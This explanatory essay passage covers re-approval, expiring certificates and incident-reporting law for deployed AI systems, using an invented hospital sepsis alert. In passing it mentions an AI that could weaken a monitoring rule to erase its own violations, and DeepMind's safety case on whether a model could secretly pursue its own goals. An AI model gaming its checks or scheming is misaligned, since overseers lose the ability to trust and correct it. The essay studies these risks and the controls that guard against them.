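The "antibiotic time" field shows how misclassifying a failure leads to the wrong repair. Suppose the alert flags a patient who reaches 10 points, and an antibiotic order adds 3. Before the upgrade, a woman with 8 points from her other readings would reach 11 when a doctor ordered the drug, and the alert would flag her. After the upgrade, the field stays empty until a nurse gives the dose, so she would stay at 8 points for another 70 minutes.

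The hospital notices that patients with 8 points now have sepsis more often than before. It calls this concept drift and asks the supplier to retrain the alert on records from after the upgrade. The retrained alert learns that 8 points without an antibiotic time is a warning sign, and it flags the woman promptly. But it also flags many other patients with 8 points whom no doctor suspects of infection. In a sample of 1,000 patients, 100 of them septic, the original alert caught 85 and raised 90 false alarms. If the retrained alert also catches 85 but raises 200 false alarms, the share of its alerts that are true falls from 49% to 30%. The retraining makes up for missing antibiotic times, which were in the pharmacy's records throughout.

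The repair will also cause a new error if the records supplier later discovers the mistake and goes back to sending the order time, because the retrained alert will treat each order as a dose. Doctors cancel some orders before a nurse gives the drug, often because they have ruled out an infection, so an order is weaker evidence of sepsis than a dose. The alert will overestimate the risk, and the hospital will see another apparent case of drift.

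The right repair is to reconnect the field to the order time and run version 4.1 on a few days of recorded cases to confirm that the alerts come when they used to. Version 4.1 keeps its certificate, whereas the retrained version would have needed a new one.

Retraining can be right after a semantic change if the change is permanent. If the hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, it first has to restate what the alert should detect, then relabel its older records to match. If it retrains without relabelling, on nine months of old labels and three months of new ones, the training data will mix two definitions.

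Mistaking drift for another class of failure also does damage. After the walk-in clinic closed, the hospital could have misclassified the extra patients as a boundary breach and blocked the alert for anyone with a minor complaint, even though the certificate covers those patients and a few of them have sepsis.

### Which changes need a new approval

Regulators have had to decide which changes to a product are large enough to require a new approval. Four regimes answer this differently.

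In aviation, a standard called DO-330 governs software tools that help engineers build or check aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises its three cases:

- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all the same as before, the earlier qualification stands.
- If only the surroundings have changed, it stands provided that the applicant shows the new ones to be equivalent.
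- If the tool has changed, the applicant must qualify it again, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier work still counts.

A change, large or small, matters only if it alters the relationship between the tool's output and the safety objectives that rely on it. The qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds.

Common Criteria handles changed products through a process called *assurance continuity*. The developer writes an analysis of what changed and how it affects the certified security claims. If the national authority agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. A major change requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

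The FDA normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to its intended use. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks. The FDA reviews it along with the device. A plan for the sepsis alert might allow the supplier to retrain it every quarter if sensitivity stays at 85% or more and specificity at 90% or more. The alert retrained on the redefined field, with 200 false alarms among 900 patients, has a specificity of 78%, so the supplier could not have released it under the plan, but the failed test would not have shown that the field had changed.

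The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Changes to a continuously learning system do not count if the provider specified them in advance, an approach similar to the FDA's plans. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the definition as unclear and points out that the provider decides whether a change meets it.

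None of the last three regimes would clearly require re-approval after the walk-in clinic closed, because nobody changed the alert or its purpose. The same is true of the "antibiotic time" case, because the change happened in the records system. These regimes rely on monitoring to detect such events. Under a rule like DO-330's, the hospital would have to show that the new surroundings were equivalent to the old ones, although the standard was written for tools whose behaviour engineers can trace to requirements. Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods break down for AI systems as a whole, because the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical.

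### Certificates that expire or list their own triggers

Zietsman proposes applying the aviation default to the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and company policies. Each document would state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them occurs, and who must start the review. The invented hospital's certificate has an end date but no list of events. It could have listed a fall in the share of septic patients below 5%, any update to the alert or the records system, and any new definition of sepsis. The clinic's closure would then have led to a review before a tired doctor dismissed a true alert.

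Such a list is harder to write when nobody knows which signs to watch. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case is valid and why. DeepMind's published policy assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would too. The external reviewers object that developers are deliberately improving some of the relevant abilities because they make products more useful. They want the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

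The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If the reviewers are right, a certificate that expired only when a model became stealthier would remain in force while the model gained other ways to do harm.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes putting the expiry date into a digitally signed licence that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check by computer. The issuer could suspend or revoke the licence after a serious incident, drift or a change in the law. Those checking it would learn of a revocation quickly, but nobody has tried the scheme. Its scoring rule also needs work. It requires a minimum score on each of five measures, including expected harm, so read literally it would reject a system whose expected harm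 was too low.

A certificate may also have to change what it requires. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) considers rules of the form "after event A, event B must follow within a set time, at least 90% of the time", such as a hospital rule that staff must respond to a low-blood-oxygen alarm. If the patients, staffing or sensors change, staff may start to break the rule often, and the monitor's results cannot show whether the rule no longer fits or care has become worse. An AI system that could rewrite the rule freely could remove the violations by weakening the rule.

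Lanotte therefore lets the AI only propose a revision, and a separate program decides whether to adopt it:

1. The program checks that the revision leaves the parts that the designers protected unchanged and keeps its numbers within limits they set.
2. It collects new cases that arise after the AI has chosen the revision, because a rule chosen to fit old cases will naturally look good on them.
3. It tests the success rate on all cases and, separately, on the protected ones.
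4. If both pass, the revision applies to later events only. An alarm that sounded under the old rule stays subject to it.

The separate test on protected cases matters because an overall average can hide failures among them. Suppose staff respond in time to 882 of 900 ordinary alarms but only 50 of 100 alarms from patients in critical condition. The overall rate is 93.2%, which meets a 90% minimum even though half of the critical patients waited too long.

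Applying the old rule to old cases also matters for investigations, because it prevents anyone from excusing a late review by changing the rule afterwards. If the hospital extends its review time from 30 to 45 minutes at 23:00, an alert that opened at 22:40 still has to be reviewed by 23:10.

Lanotte proves that the procedure limits the chance of ever adopting a revision that the cases did not support. The guarantee covers the cases in the test, and extending it to later cases requires assuming that conditions stay stable. The experiments used only synthetic data.

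### What frequent re-approval costs

According to Patel, a Common Criteria evaluation often takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the vendor changes the software partway through, weeks of recorded tests can become worthless. The external review of DeepMind's safety case for one model took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months, and the reviewers did not repeat the tests.

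The hospital's main difficulty in retesting is seeing enough patients. Repeating the original test requires 100 patients with sepsis. Since 2% of its patients now have sepsis, the hospital has to see about 5,000 to find that many, which takes 20 days if the department sees 250 a day. Physicians then have to confirm the diagnoses. If the supplier released an update every two weeks, each new version would arrive before the hospital had finished testing the previous one.

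Recorded cases can make re-approval faster after some changes. If only the software has changed, the hospital can run the new version on the inputs it stored from the last test and have results the same day. After drift in the world, the stored cases no longer represent the hospital's patients, so it has to wait for new ones. The hospital can therefore also use the class of failure to estimate how long re-approval will take.

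Protecting small groups of patients takes even more data. Suppose staff respond in time to 95% of alarms from critical patients, and the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 600 alarms from these patients. If they account for one alarm in ten, the hospital must wait for about 6,000 alarms in total.

The chance of a mistake also adds up over repeated approvals, as it does in daily monitoring. To limit the total to 5% over ten re-approvals, the hospital can allow 0.5% each time, but then it needs about 1,060 critical alarms per approval instead of 600. Lanotte's procedure spreads a fixed total chance of a mistake over all revisions.

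The law can also make repairs expensive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system of a type already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The maker must then meet every requirement, including a conformity assessment. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company whose sepsis alert had drifted in 2029 would have a reason not to retrain it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

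A better compromise is to renew only the claims that a change affects, as under DO-330, and to list a few events that require a full review. This depends on someone watching for those events. TRENDS Research & Advisory cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small companies did.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

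| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
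| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| US vehicle safety rules | Vehicle manufacturers | A safety defect | Five working days after the manufacturer determines that one exists |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that indirect harm can include a wrong medical analysis that hurts a patient only after a doctor acts on it. The Commission's draft guidance predates the July amendments.

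The deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link to the system, and in any case within ten days. *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report, with a full one to follow. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

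*Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The original Act called for a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The amended version replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union did not postpone them. They seem to bind almost nobody yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act. Even after 2028, the makers of a sepsis alert would report most harm to patients under the EU's medical device rules, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

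The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

In the United States, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it defines critical safety incidents as injury or death from stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's law uses the same definition, though an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or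 a billion dollars in damage. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) is the source for the 72-hour deadline and start date. Neither law would cover the invented hospital's alert, which is not a frontier model.

### Why the trigger is harm, and what that hides

Nearly all of these duties depend on how bad the outcome was. The causal link in Article 73 is between the AI system and the harm, so a boundary breach and a semantic change lead to the same kind of report if each kills a patient, and neither leads to a report if nobody is hurt.

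This makes sense because a death is usually clear within days, while finding out why a system failed can take months. A company that had to report only certain causes could also avoid reporting by classifying a failure under a different cause.

But the authorities then see only a small and uneven share of failures. Suppose 200 hospitals install the same records upgrade, and the sepsis alert runs 70 minutes late in all of them. In four, a patient suffers serious harm and staff suspect the alert. The authorities receive four reports of late treatment, perhaps in four countries, and the other 196 hospitals have nothing to report. Somebody can warn those hospitals if staff identify the redefined field in their reports, but reports that describe only the harm look like four ordinary delays.

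The reports also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. Suppose boundary breaches and semantic changes each seriously harm 100 patients in a year, and staff trace 60 of the breach cases to the AI system but only 10 of the semantic-change cases. A regulator counting reports would conclude that breaches were six times as common, and might spend its money on age checks.

Collecting near misses would help, because they have the same causes as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries do this systematically, but no widely adopted system does it for AI. They also argue that one database can classify by both cause and harm, because the two classifications serve different purposes.

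Regulators could keep harm as the trigger for reporting and ask for the cause later, because a 72-hour report can rarely contain more than the harm and the version of the system. The first report under Article 73 can be incomplete, so it could give the class of failure as "undetermined". The full report would identify the certificate, the class, the investigator's confidence in that class and the change that caused the failure.

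American vehicle recalls already come closest to this. A manufacturer must report a safety defect even if nobody has been hurt, and the form has fields for its cause and remedy. Crash reports would not have revealed the school bus violations, because Waymo's cars had not hit anyone. Since Waymo had to put its explanation in writing, NHTSA could compare it with the violations that followed.
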